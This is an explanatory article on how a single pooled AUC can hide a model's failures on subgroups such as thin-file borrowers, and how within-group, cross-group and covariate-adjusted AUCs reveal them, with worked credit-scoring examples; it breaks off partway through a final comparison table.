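# Why an overall AUC can hide subgroup failures, and how slice-based evaluation finds them

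## What does AUC measure, and what is a subgroup failure?

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a model's scores separate two kinds of case, such as borrowers who default and borrowers who repay, or fraudulent and honest payments. An AUC of 1 means that every case of the first kind scores higher than every case of the second. Random scores produce an AUC of about 0.5. Lenders, researchers and bank supervisors rely heavily on AUC, usually as one figure for a whole test set. That figure can be high even when the scores are close to useless for some part of the population.

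Throughout, a positive is a default or a fraud, and a negative is a case with neither. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) follows European Banking Authority guidelines, under which a borrower defaults when they fall more than 90 days behind on any material credit obligation, or when one of several other events occurs, such as bankruptcy or a write-off. The paper counts a borrower as a positive if any of these events happens within 12 months after the assessment.

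### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A classifier of this kind gives each case a score, and a higher score means the case looks more like a positive. The score may be a probability, such as a 4% chance of default, or a number on an arbitrary scale. To act on it, a lender picks a threshold and declines every applicant who scores above it. A fraud team likewise blocks or reviews payments that score above its threshold.

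Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The true positive rate is the share of positives that score above it, such as the fraction of would-be defaulters a lender catches. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that score above it, such as the fraction of good customers the lender turns away. *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, a 2005 report from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, calls these the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Its scores run the other way, with low numbers for risky borrowers, as many consumer credit scores do. Anyone computing an AUC has to know the direction first, because reading a score backwards turns an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2.

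Lowering the threshold catches more defaulters but also turns away more applicants who would have repaid. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this trade-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For example, among five applicants, the two who default might have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the three who repay might have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

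| Position of the threshold | Applicants above it | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.8 | 1 defaulter | 1/2 | 0 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 defaulter, 1 repayer | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.4 | 2 defaulters, 1 repayer | 1 | 1/3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 2 defaulters, 2 repayers | 1 | 2/3 |
| Below 0.1 | Everyone | 1 | 1 |

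These points form a staircase from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. Over the first third of the horizontal axis the curve has a height of 1/2, which gives an area of 1/6. Over the remaining two thirds its height is 1, which adds 2/3. The total is 5/6, or about 0.83.

### Why the area is a count of pairs

A much simpler way to get the same number is to pair each defaulter with each repayer and find the fraction of pairs in which the defaulter has the higher score. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The defaulter at 0.8 scores higher than all three repayers, and the defaulter at 0.4 scores higher than the repayers at 0.3 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.6, so the defaulter has the higher score in five of the six pairs.

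The match is no coincidence. Slide the threshold down from the top. Each time it passes a repayer, the curve moves right by one third, because there are three repayers. Its height at that moment is the share of defaulters who already lie above the threshold, which is the share who outscore that particular repayer. So each repayer contributes a column one third wide and as tall as the fraction of defaulters who beat them, and adding up the columns gives the fraction of all pairs in the right order. With a continuous range of scores the columns become infinitely thin and the sum becomes an integral. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) sets out the derivation, which comes down to one line:

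AUC = ∫ TPR(t) f(t) dt = P(a random positive outscores a random negative)

Here TPR(t) is the true positive rate at threshold t, and f is the density of the negatives' scores.

Ties count as half. If the repayer at 0.3 had scored 0.4, level with the second defaulter, the tally would be 4.5 out of 6 and the AUC 0.75. Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave radiologists this rule in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, where each pair scores 1, ½ or 0 and the AUC is the average. In their worked example, a single reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. The average over the 2,958 pairs was 0.893. The AUC can be interpreted as a probability whatever the shape of the two score distributions.

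Lenders often quote a rescaled version, the Gini coefficient, also known as the accuracy ratio:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Random ranking then gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 1, so the five applicants above have a Gini of about 0.67. The Basel Committee reported that Ginis in practice tended to fall between 50% and 80%, or AUCs between 0.75 and 0.90. They can be lower in some markets. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, practitioners consistently named the Gini as their measure of a model, but the likely Ginis, given the default rates they reported, ranged from below zero to 25% at most. A Gini of 25% is an AUC of about 0.63, and a negative Gini means the model ranks borrowers worse than chance.

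### Why lenders and supervisors use it

AUC is appealing partly because it needs no threshold. The right threshold depends on the cost of a bad loan, the cost of a lost customer and the money available to lend, and the people building a model may know none of these. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), a study of default prediction, prefers threshold-free measures because a single threshold can be arbitrary.

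AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it still gives weight to all of them. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that AUC equals one half plus the average, over all thresholds, of the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The average gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20% and so on, including cut-offs that nobody would use. In the paper's example, a lender has ten applicants, five of whom will repay, and money for three loans. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B an AUC of 0.72, yet A's three top-ranked applicants include a defaulter, while B's all repay. A has the higher AUC because it is better at ordering applicants whom the lender would reject anyway.

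AUC's other attraction is how it handles the base rate, the share of a group that is positive. Defaults and frauds are rare, which makes simpler measures such as accuracy misleading. Where 2% of borrowers default, a model that flags nobody is right 98% of the time. *STRIKE* (2026), another credit-default study, warns against accuracy for this reason and uses AUC as its main measure, partly also for consistency with recent work. AUC avoids the problem because the true positive rate is calculated only from positives and the false positive rate only from negatives. If each of the three repayers above is replaced with ten identical ones, 50 of the 60 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is still 5/6. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports the same pattern in a test of six models, whose AUCs stayed mostly flat as the share of positives changed, with small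 fluctuations when positives were extremely scarce.

This holds only while the distribution of scores within each class stays fixed. If a lender enters a new market where the model gives many people who repay scores similar to those of people who default, the AUC will fall even if the default rate stays the same. The Basel Committee similarly warned that its 50% to 80% range seemed to depend strongly on the composition of the portfolio. The same model can therefore have a different AUC on a different mix of borrowers.

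Supervisors nonetheless tend to ask for one AUC per portfolio. Under the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), euro-area banks that use their own default models report the current AUC and test, at portfolio level, whether it has dropped since the model was developed. If the model became much worse at ranking a few percent of customers, the portfolio AUC might barely change.

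### What AUC leaves out: calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted probability preserves that order, so the AUC doesn't change. More generally, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) states that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve and the AUC unchanged.

Calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities are right, is separate from ranking. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the borrowers it gives a 5% chance of default do default. Banks need calibration as well as a good ranking because, as Brunholm and colleagues note, they use default probabilities to price loans, provision for losses and allocate regulatory capital. If a bank's model systematically understates those probabilities, the bank holds too little capital for its risk. The ECB instructions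 therefore include a separate calibration test, which banks apply to each rating grade and to the whole portfolio.

### Three ways to fail a subgroup

A subgroup is a part of the population that shares some property, such as being under 25 or having a thin file, meaning a credit record with few accounts or a short history. A slice is any subset of the test data on which an analyst computes a metric separately. It may match a subgroup named in advance, or it may be a set of cases that an algorithm found by searching for places where the model performs poorly. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, allow for both and break the overall AUC into contributions from comparisons within and between groups. One of their motivating examples is a fraud model with an overall AUC of 0.95 that performs poorly for elderly customers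 using mobile banking. The bank would miss frauds against those customers or keep blocking their honest payments, and it could not tell this from the overall AUC.

"Performs poorly" can mean several things, though, and it matters which.

The model may rank badly within the group. Suppose a lender's model relies on years of repayment history. Applicants with thin files have little of that history, so their scores are mostly noise. If the AUC among these applicants alone is 0.5, a randomly chosen defaulter is as likely to score below a randomly chosen repayer as above, and ranking the applicants by score is no better than ranking them at random.

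A model can also rank a group's members correctly among themselves but score the whole group too high or too low relative to everyone else. Say a lender scores recent immigrants and established residents, and the model treats a short domestic credit record as a sign of risk. Among the immigrants, a future defaulter scores 0.9 and a future repayer 0.7. Among the residents, a defaulter scores 0.6 and a repayer 0.2. The ranking within each group is perfect, but with a single threshold of 0.65, the lender declines the immigrant who would have repaid and approves the resident who will default. A group's scores may be higher because its base rate really is higher, but it is a failure if they are higher than the group's risk warrants.

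A subgroup's predicted probabilities can also be wrong without affecting any ranking. Suppose a bank's model gives salaried borrowers default probabilities between 1% and 5% and small-business owners between 10% and 20%, but the business owners default at twice the predicted rates. Doubling their predictions would fix the error without changing the order of any pair of borrowers, so every AUC, overall or by group, would stay the same. Yet the bank has priced these loans for half their actual risk. When two groups' scores overlap, the same kind of error usually also ranks one group too high or too low relative to the other, so the two faults often occur together.

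Sudjianto and Liu suggest treating a good AUC with a poor Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, as a sign of bad calibration. This is reasonable but ambiguous, because the Brier score also depends on something other than calibration. Baranovski splits it into one part that reflects calibration and another that reflects how well the scores separate the two classes, and a weakness in either part can make the Brier score worse. Comparing predicted with observed default rates within the group checks calibration more directly.

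A model trained on real data can pass two of these checks and still raise doubts on the other. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Higher scores indicated safer defendants. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, and the scores were well calibrated in each group. Yet a Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white defendant who committed a violent offence only 60.4% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3%. It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to the model, because even a perfectly calibrated score can produce such a gap when base rates differ between groups.

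## How does pooling every pair hide a weak subgroup?

An AUC is computed by counting pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so sorting the pairs by group shows how much each group contributes. With thick-file and thin-file borrowers, there are four kinds of pair: two thick-file borrowers, two thin-file borrowers, a thin-file defaulter and a thick-file repayer, or a thick-file defaulter and a thin-file repayer. The pooled AUC, computed over the whole test set, averages over all of these pairs. Only the pairs of two thin-file borrowers test whether the model can rank thin-file borrowers among themselves, and there are usually few of them.

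### Splitting the AUC by group

Suppose a test set has P positives and N negatives, and group i has Pᵢ of the positives and Nᵢ of the negatives. Each of the P × N pairs gets a mark of 1, ½ or 0, as before, and the pooled AUC is the average mark.

Every pair belongs to exactly one combination (i, j), where i is the positive's group and j is the negative's. Combination (i, j) has Pᵢ × Nⱼ pairs. If AUCᵢⱼ is their average mark, their marks add up to Pᵢ × Nⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ. Adding these totals over all combinations and dividing by P × N gives

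Pooled AUC = Σ wᵢⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢ / P) × (Nⱼ / N)

The sum runs over all i and j. The pair weight wᵢⱼ is group i's share of the positives times group j's share of the negatives, and the weights add up to 1. When i and j are the same group, AUCᵢⱼ is that group's within-group AUC. When they differ, it is a cross-group AUC. The formula is exact for any scores, as long as everyone belongs to one and only one group. A group with no positives has no within-group AUC, but that term has zero weight, and the group's negatives still count in pairs with other groups' positives.

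Sudjianto and Liu illustrate the formula with six records in two clusters. Cluster 1 has positives at 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative at 0.4. Cluster 2 has a positive at 0.6 and negatives at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Weight | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | Cluster 1 | 2 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | 4 | 4/9 | 1 |
| Cluster 2 | Cluster 1 | 1 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Cluster 2 | Cluster 2 | 2 | 2/9 | 0.5 |

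The pooled AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The only pair in the wrong order is inside cluster 2, where the positive at 0.6 scores below the negative at 0.7. Only one of that cluster's two pairs is in the right order, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Two pairs are too few to judge a real model, but the calculation is the same with two million.

The order of i and j matters and is easy to mix up. Sudjianto and Liu mix it up in another example, a credit model with three segments. Segment 1 is young adults with little credit history, and segment 3 is seniors with irregular cash flows. The pooled AUC is 0.90, the within-group AUCs are 0.62 for the young adults and 0.70 for the seniors, and AUC₃₁ is 0.60. Sudjianto and Liu take AUC₃₁ to mean that seniors often score below young adults who are positives. By their own definition, though, it compares positives among the seniors with negatives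 among the young adults. If a positive is a default, young adults who will repay outscore seniors who will default about 40% of the time, so the people at risk of an unfair refusal are the creditworthy young adults. The figures are invented, and without segment sizes a reader can't check whether they average to 0.90.

### Who found the decomposition first?

In 2019, Kallus and Zhou stated as a proposition that the AUC can be split into within-group and cross-group parts, for any number of groups. Their formula uses each group's share of the positives and of the negatives, and multiplying those shares gives the pair weights above. Sudjianto and Liu write that, to their knowledge, their decomposition into within-cluster and cross-cluster parts is the first formal one, but it is the same result.

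Others had used the decomposition in the meantime. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility*, designed a method that changes how two groups' rankings interleave but keeps the order within each group. The within-group terms therefore stay fixed, and the method can affect the pooled AUC only through the two cross-group terms, which they weight by the number of pairs. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, derived the decomposition from the law of total probability while studying models trained on patients whom doctors test too rarely. Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan (2022), in *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance*, split the AUC's shortfall from 1 in the same way. Sudjianto and Liu cite none of these papers. The proof is short, so somebody may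 well have written it down before 2019 too, and biostatisticians had by then spent decades on the closely related problem of pooled ROC curves.

### How little a small group weighs

If a group has 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, only 10% × 10% = 1% of all pairs fall within it. Another 18% pair a member with a non-member, and the remaining 81% don't involve the group. The within-group share falls with the square of the group's size, so a failure within a small group barely changes the pooled AUC. The table shows the effect when a group's within-group AUC drops from 0.85 to 0.5 and nothing else changes.

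| Group's share of each class | Weight of its within-group pairs | Fall in pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0035 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.014 |
| 30% | 9% | 0.032 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.088 |

A pooled AUC can hide a model's failure even on a very large group. Suppose a model gives half the population a score of 0.5 regardless of outcome. In the other half, every positive gets 0.9 and every negative gets 0.1. If both halves have the same base rate, a quarter of all positive-negative pairs are ties within the first half, and every other pair is in the right order. The pooled AUC is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, even though the scores within the first half contain no information about who will default.

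The weights also help locate a model's errors, because each combination of groups contributes wᵢⱼ × (1 − AUCᵢⱼ) to the shortfall from a perfect AUC. Tafvizi and colleagues applied this to a model of defaults at Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender that graded its loans from A (best) to G. The AUC was close to zero for pairs in which the defaulter had a grade A loan and the repayer a grade G loan, but these were only 1% of all pairs, and a default on a grade A loan is hard for anyone to predict. Pairs within grade C had a higher AUC, 0.56, but made up 9% of the total, so four times as many of them were in the wrong order. A developer who wants to raise the pooled AUC should therefore start with grade C.

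The same sum can also be used to check published figures. Tafvizi and colleagues also studied a model that uses US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They report that pairs in which both people are husbands make up 2% of all pairs, have an AUC of 0.76 against 0.88 overall, and contain most of the room for improvement. These claims can't all be right, because 2% of the pairs at an AUC of 0.76 would account for only about half a percentage point of the 12-point shortfall from a perfect AUC of 1.

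### A thin-file group ranked at random

For a larger, more realistic example, suppose a lender has records of 10,000 borrowers. Of the 9,000 with thick files, 450 defaulted, and of the 1,000 with thin files, 200 did. The model scores borrowers on an arbitrary scale, with higher scores for higher predicted risk. Among thick-file borrowers who repaid, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of thick-file defaulters have the same spread but a mean about 1.47 higher, which makes the within-group AUC 0.85. Thin-file scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5, whether or not the borrower defaulted. The model therefore rates thin-file borrowers as riskier on average, but its scores don't separate those who defaulted from those who repaid.

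When both sets of scores are normal, the AUC for any combination of groups is

AUCᵢⱼ = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋) / √(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positives' scores, μ₋ and σ₋ are those of the negatives' scores, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a thin-file defaulter against a thick-file repayer, this is Φ(1.2 / √1.25), or about 0.86.

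| Defaulter | Repayer | Pairs | Weight | AUC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick file | Thick file | 3,847,500 | 63.3% | 0.850 | 0.538 |
| Thin file | Thick file | 1,710,000 | 28.1% | 0.858 | 0.242 |
| Thick file | Thin file | 360,000 | 5.9% | 0.594 | 0.035 |
| Thin file | Thin file | 160,000 | 2.6% | 0.500 | 0.013 |

The contributions add up to a pooled AUC of about 0.83, well within the range banking supervisors have found normal. Thin-file borrowers account for nearly a third of the defaults, but pairs within their group are only 2.6% of all pairs. Raising their within-group AUC from 0.5 to 0.85, with the other terms fixed, would add only 0.009 to the pooled figure. Ranking every defaulter in the group below every repayer in it would subtract only 0.013.

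Thin-file borrowers affect the pooled AUC much more through the pairs that match their defaulters with thick-file repayers. The model ranks 86% of these pairs correctly simply because it gives thin-file borrowers high scores in general. The differences among thin-file scores lower the pooled AUC. If the lender replaced all 1,000 thin-file scores with 1.2, the pooled AUC would rise by 0.008 to 0.836, even though the scores would no longer rank thin-file borrowers against one another. That gain is nearly as large as the 0.009 above.

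Holding the other terms fixed understates what a real repair would achieve. A model that could tell thin-file defaulters from thin-file repayers would give the defaulters higher scores, which would also put them further above the thick-file repayers. If the group's average score stays at 1.2 and the standard deviation within each outcome stays at 0.5, while the gap between defaulters' and repayers' average scores grows until the within-group AUC is 0.85, the pooled AUC rises by about 0.037. Roughly three quarters of that gain comes from cross-group pairs. So the pooled AUC may well reflect an improvement for thin-file borrowers after someone makes it, but a lender who sees a pooled AUC of 0.83 beforehand has no reason to look for the problem.

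Correcting a weak slice can lower the pooled AUC. Tafvizi and colleagues give an example with three slices of two records each. Slices A and C each have a negative scored 0.1 and a positive scored 0.5. Slice B ranks its pair in the wrong order, with the negative at 0.3 and the positive at 0.2. The pooled AUC is 8/9. If a developer corrects slice B by moving its negative to 0.6 and its positive to 0.7, every slice has a perfect AUC, but the pooled AUC drops to 7/9 because slice B's negative now scores higher than the positives in A and C. A team that accepts only changes that raise the pooled AUC would reject this correction.

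### How base rates alone can produce a high AUC

Differences in base rate between groups affect the overall AUC because they change the pair weights, even though a change in the overall base rate need not affect it.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores three groups of 100 people with base rates of 2%, 10% and 60%. It gives everyone in a group the same score, with higher scores for groups with higher base rates. All pairs within a group are ties, so each group's AUC is 0.5. Across the groups, the 72 positives and 228 negatives form 16,416 pairs. In 12,260 of them, the positive comes from a riskier group than the negative and has the higher score. In 660, it comes from a safer group and has the lower score. The other 3,496 pairs are ties and count as half. The pooled AUC is therefore (12,260 + 1,748) / 16,416, or about 0.853, even though the model uses only three distinct scores.

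Marketing systems have the same problem. *Your 85 AUC Is Probably a Lie (Here's the Math)*, a post on the forum of the software company Pega, describes a portfolio of actions, each with its own model to predict its chance of success. The pooled AUC can be 0.85 even when every model is pure noise, if success rates differ enough between actions. Pega instead reports a weighted average of the AUCs for the separate actions, and the post warns that this will look low compared with the pooled figures users may be used to.

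This effect has almost no limit. If two equally large groups have base rates of 1% and 99%, a score based only on group membership has a pooled AUC of 0.99. More generally, Michael and Tian show in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve* that the AUC across a population of clusters can approach 1 while the average AUC inside a cluster approaches 0.5. They treat this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups produces a pattern that conflicts with the one inside each group.

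The AUC of 0.853 accurately measures how well the scores sort all 300 people in the example. That sorting is useful to a lender choosing among all of them, who does much better by avoiding the group with a 60% default rate. But the overall AUC does not show that the model can tell one member of a group from another.

An analyst also can't tell from the scores and outcomes alone whether a group difference is worth using. Michael and Tian compare two medical cases where the AUC is high across patients but 0.5 within them. In the first, the measurement is something like the amount of HIV in the blood. It differs between patients for reasons that matter to the diagnosis, while the variation within a patient is measurement error, so the high AUC is the right one to use. In the second, the measurement is the dose of a drug that may not work. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so the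 high AUC reflects the doctors' choices and could badly mislead someone who wants to know about the drug. The data might look identical in the two cases, so an analyst has to know where the group differences came from.

### How shifted scores hide a good ranking

Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is in any group. For example, suppose group A has a positive scored 0.9 and a negative scored 0.7, and group B has a positive scored 0.5 and a negative scored 0.3. The AUC within each group is 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because one of the four positive-negative pairs is in the wrong order, with group B's positive scoring below group A's negative. Adding 0.4 to both of group B's scores would raise the pooled AUC to 1 without changing the order within either group.

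More groups make it worse. Suppose K groups of equal size have the same base rate, a perfect ranking inside each group, and score ranges that don't overlap. Within-group pairs are 1/K of the total and are all in the right order. For any two groups, the pairs whose positive comes from the higher-scoring group are right and the equally numerous pairs with the groups reversed are wrong, so half the cross-group pairs are right. The pooled AUC is therefore

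1/K + ½ × (1 − 1/K) = ½ + 1/(2K)

With ten groups, the overall AUC is 0.55, barely above chance, even though the model never misorders two members of the same group. Michael and Tian show that the AUC inside each cluster can approach 1 while the AUC across the population stays close to 0.5.

Dividing a population into more segments leaves fewer pairs within each one. Sudjianto and Liu split a card-fraud model's pooled AUC of 0.771 by cluster and found that cross-cluster pairs contributed 0.651 of it. With many segments, a pooled AUC mostly measures how scores in different segments compare with one another.

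Radiologists knew by the early 1980s that shifted scores can lower a pooled ROC curve. Two readers may be equally good at spotting abnormal scans, but if one gives high ratings more readily, the ROC curve for their pooled ratings will lie below the curve for either reader. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, trace this point to a 1982 radiology text and make it part of a general theory.

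### The covariate-adjusted AUC

In this literature, a covariate is any further property of a case that may affect its score, such as a patient's age or the hospital that ran the test. In *Stratification in Nonparametric ROC Studies* (1994), Sukhatme and Beam developed methods that stratify the positives, the negatives or both when outside factors influence a diagnostic test. Janes and Pepe later defined a single curve that compares each positive only with negatives that have the same covariate value.

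Janes and Pepe's main example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have higher PSA anyway. A pooled ROC curve therefore partly reflects how well PSA separates older men from younger ones, even though doctors already know their patients' ages. Janes and Pepe argue that PSA's accuracy among men of the same age is of much more interest.

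When the covariate is a group, the adjusted AUC is easy to compute. For each positive, find the fraction of negatives in the same group who have lower scores, with ties as half. Then average these fractions over all the positives. Within a group the average fraction is the within-group AUC, so the result is

Adjusted AUC = Σ (Pᵢ / P) × AUCᵢᵢ

The adjusted AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative from the same group. In the lending example, the 450 thick-file defaulters outscore an average of 85% of thick-file non-defaulters, and the 200 thin-file defaulters outscore an average of 50% of thin-file non-defaulters. Averaging over all 650 defaulters gives an adjusted AUC of 0.742.

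| Example | Pooled AUC | Adjusted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six records, one cluster at chance | 0.889 | 0.833 |
| Thick-file and thin-file borrowers | 0.828 | 0.742 |
| Three groups, scores reflect base rates only | 0.853 | 0.500 |
| Two groups with shifted scores | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The pooled figure can thus be too high or too low. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) shows both errors with one simulated test. The test is equally accurate at two study centres, but people without the disease score higher at one centre than at the other. When 36% of the people at the low-scoring centre and 83% at the high-scoring centre have the disease, the pooled ROC curve lies above the true curve for each centre. When 50% have the disease at both centres, the pooled curve lies below the true curve.

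The adjusted AUC weights each group by its share of the positives, and the choice of weights matters a good deal. In the lending example, weighting the two within-group AUCs by their number of pairs instead would give 0.836, because 96% of the within-group pairs are thick-file. That average is slightly higher than the pooled AUC and hides the thin-file failure just as well.

Even with the better weights, an adjusted AUC is an average. A lender who sees 0.742 can't tell whether the model is mediocre for everyone or good for one group and useless for another. The adjusted AUC also ignores cross-group pairs, which is why the shifted groups get a perfect 1 in the table. The curve behind that 1 describes a lender who sets a separate threshold for each group to keep their false positive rates equal, and a lender with one threshold for everybody would do worse.

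Janes and colleagues have a more basic objection to the adjusted AUC, and to AUCs in general, which is that doctors never have to decide which of two patients is the sick one. The researchers would rather report the share of positives that a test catches when the false positive rate in every group is fixed at an acceptable level.

*A new test for assessing the covariate effect* (2024) provides a statistical test for the difference between the pooled and adjusted curves. A significant difference is evidence that groups matter, but the absence of one doesn't rule out a weak subgroup. Janes and Pepe point out that the two curves coincide whenever the negatives' scores have the same distribution in every group. Suppose thin-file and thick-file repayers have identical score distributions, and thin-file defaulters have that distribution too. The thin-file AUC is then 0.5, even though the pooled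 and adjusted curves are the same.

All of these calculations need somebody to divide the population into groups first. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, do without the division. They compute an AUC around one chosen person x from all the pairs in the data, and weight each pair by how closely both of its members resemble x:

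Local AUC(x) = Σ w(x, k) w(x, l) × mark(k, l) / Σ w(x, k) w(x, l)

Here k runs over the positives and l over the negatives, and the mark is 1, ½ or 0 as before. If every weight is the same, the formula returns the pooled AUC. If the weight is 1 for members of x's group and 0 for everyone else, it returns the within-group AUC. Ren and colleagues use an intermediate weighting, (1 − d)¹⁵, where d is the average difference between two people across all their recorded features, scaled from 0 to 1. A person at a distance of 0.1 from x gets a weight of about 0.2, and a person at 0.3 gets about 0.005. If the recorded features include file length, the result for a borrower with a thin file depends mostly on other borrowers with similar records.

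## Which pairs should a subgroup be judged on?

A within-group AUC uses only pairs of a group's own members, which are a small part of the pairs those members appear in. In the lending example, the 1,000 thin-file borrowers appear in 2.23 million pairs, and only 7% of these contain two thin-file borrowers. The rest contain one thin-file and one thick-file borrower, and they matter to any lender that scores both groups on the same scale. Researchers have built several metrics from different selections of these pairs, and a model can look fair on one metric and unfair on another.

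### One grid for the metrics

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives each kind of pair its own AUC and calls everyone outside the subgroup the background. Here, AUC(g, r) denotes the AUC for pairs whose positive comes from subgroup g and whose negative comes from the background, r.

| | Negative from the subgroup | Negative from the background |
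|---|---|---|
| Positive from the subgroup | Subgroup AUC = AUC(g, g) | BNSP AUC = AUC(g, r) |
| Positive from the background | BPSN AUC = AUC(r, g) | AUC(r, r), which doesn't involve the subgroup |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive". Each group is compared with all the examples outside it, so the grid also works when groups overlap, as when one comment mentions two religions.

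The subgroup AUC is the within-group AUC, so adding the same amount to every member's score leaves it unchanged. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, prove this for a score made of a group term plus a term for personal traits. Two members of one group share the group term, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. It doesn't cancel between members of different groups, so raising the term for group A puts more of A's positives above B's negatives, and also more of A's negatives above B's positives.

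Kallus and Zhou trained a heart-disease model on 4,658 people from the Framingham study. Its within-group AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. But the model scored men who developed the disease above women who didn't 79.5% of the time, and women who developed it above men who didn't only 73.7% of the time.

A low BPSN AUC means the group's negatives score about as high as other people's positives, so at many thresholds they become false positives. A low BNSP AUC means the group's positives score about as low as other people's negatives, so the model tends to miss them. For thin-file borrowers, the BPSN AUC is 0.594 and the BNSP AUC is 0.858, so the lender will turn away many thin-file applicants who would have repaid.

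Either figure can mislead when reported alone. A lender that gave every thin-file borrower the highest possible score would get a perfect BNSP AUC and a BPSN AUC of zero. Neither figure measures the ranking within the group, so the thin-file BNSP AUC of 0.858 looks good even though the scores within the group are noise.

### Cross-group gaps and balanced versions

Kallus and Zhou's name for a cross-group AUC is xAUC. It compares two named groups, a and b, and with only two groups in the data it is the same as the BNSP AUC for a and the BPSN AUC for b. They focus on the difference between the two directions:

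xAUC disparity = AUC(a, b) − AUC(b, a)

If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the disparity is positive whenever the average score of group a's positives plus the average score of its negatives exceeds the same sum for group b. The disparity therefore mainly reflects one group scoring higher than the other.

A ranking can have zero disparity and still be poor, because it may be equally bad in both directions. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with nine cases whose original ranking has a disparity of 0.75. Two ways of re-interleaving the groups each bring it to zero, but one has a pooled AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

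Kallus and Zhou also define balanced versions, which compare one group's positives with all negatives, or all positives with one group's negatives. If the group has a share p of the positives and a share n of the negatives, these are

AUC(g, all) = n × AUC(g, g) + (1 − n) × AUC(g, r)

AUC(all, g) = p × AUC(g, g) + (1 − p) × AUC(r, g)

A gap in the first version means that one group's positives are harder to distinguish from all the negatives, and a gap in the second means that one group's negatives are easier to mistake for positives. Each version averages two cells of the grid, so a good cell can cancel a bad one. In the lending example, AUC(g, all) is 0.828 for both thin-file and thick-file borrowers. An auditor who used only that version would find no difference between the groups, even though the model ranks one well and the other at random. The other version is 0.565 for thin files and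 0.853 for thick files, a gap the auditor would notice.

### One number per group

With k groups there are k² within-group and cross-group AUCs, or 16 for four groups. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, reduce these to one per group. Their group-level AUC, or gAUC, covers every pair with at least one member of the group:

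gAUC(g) = [pn × AUC(g, g) + p(1 − n) × AUC(g, r) + (1 − p)n × AUC(r, g)] / (p + n − pn)

It falls when a group's members are in many misordered pairs, whoever the other person in each pair is. That makes it a quick way to scan a long list of groups, but it has two weaknesses.

One drawback is that it doesn't separate scores that are too high from scores that are too low. A group whose scores are too high can have a poor BPSN AUC and an excellent BNSP AUC, and the average of the two may look normal. Wang, Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and accept it in exchange for a simpler summary.

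Within-group pairs also count for very little when the group is small. If a group has 5% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, only 2.6% of the pairs in its gAUC lie within it. A drop in its within-group AUC from 0.85 to 0.5 would lower the gAUC by 0.009. The gAUC was meant to measure performance on one group, but it can still hide poor ranking within a small group, though less than a pooled AUC does.

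| Metric | Pairs | Thin file | Thick file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC | AUC(g, g) | 0.500 | 0.850 |
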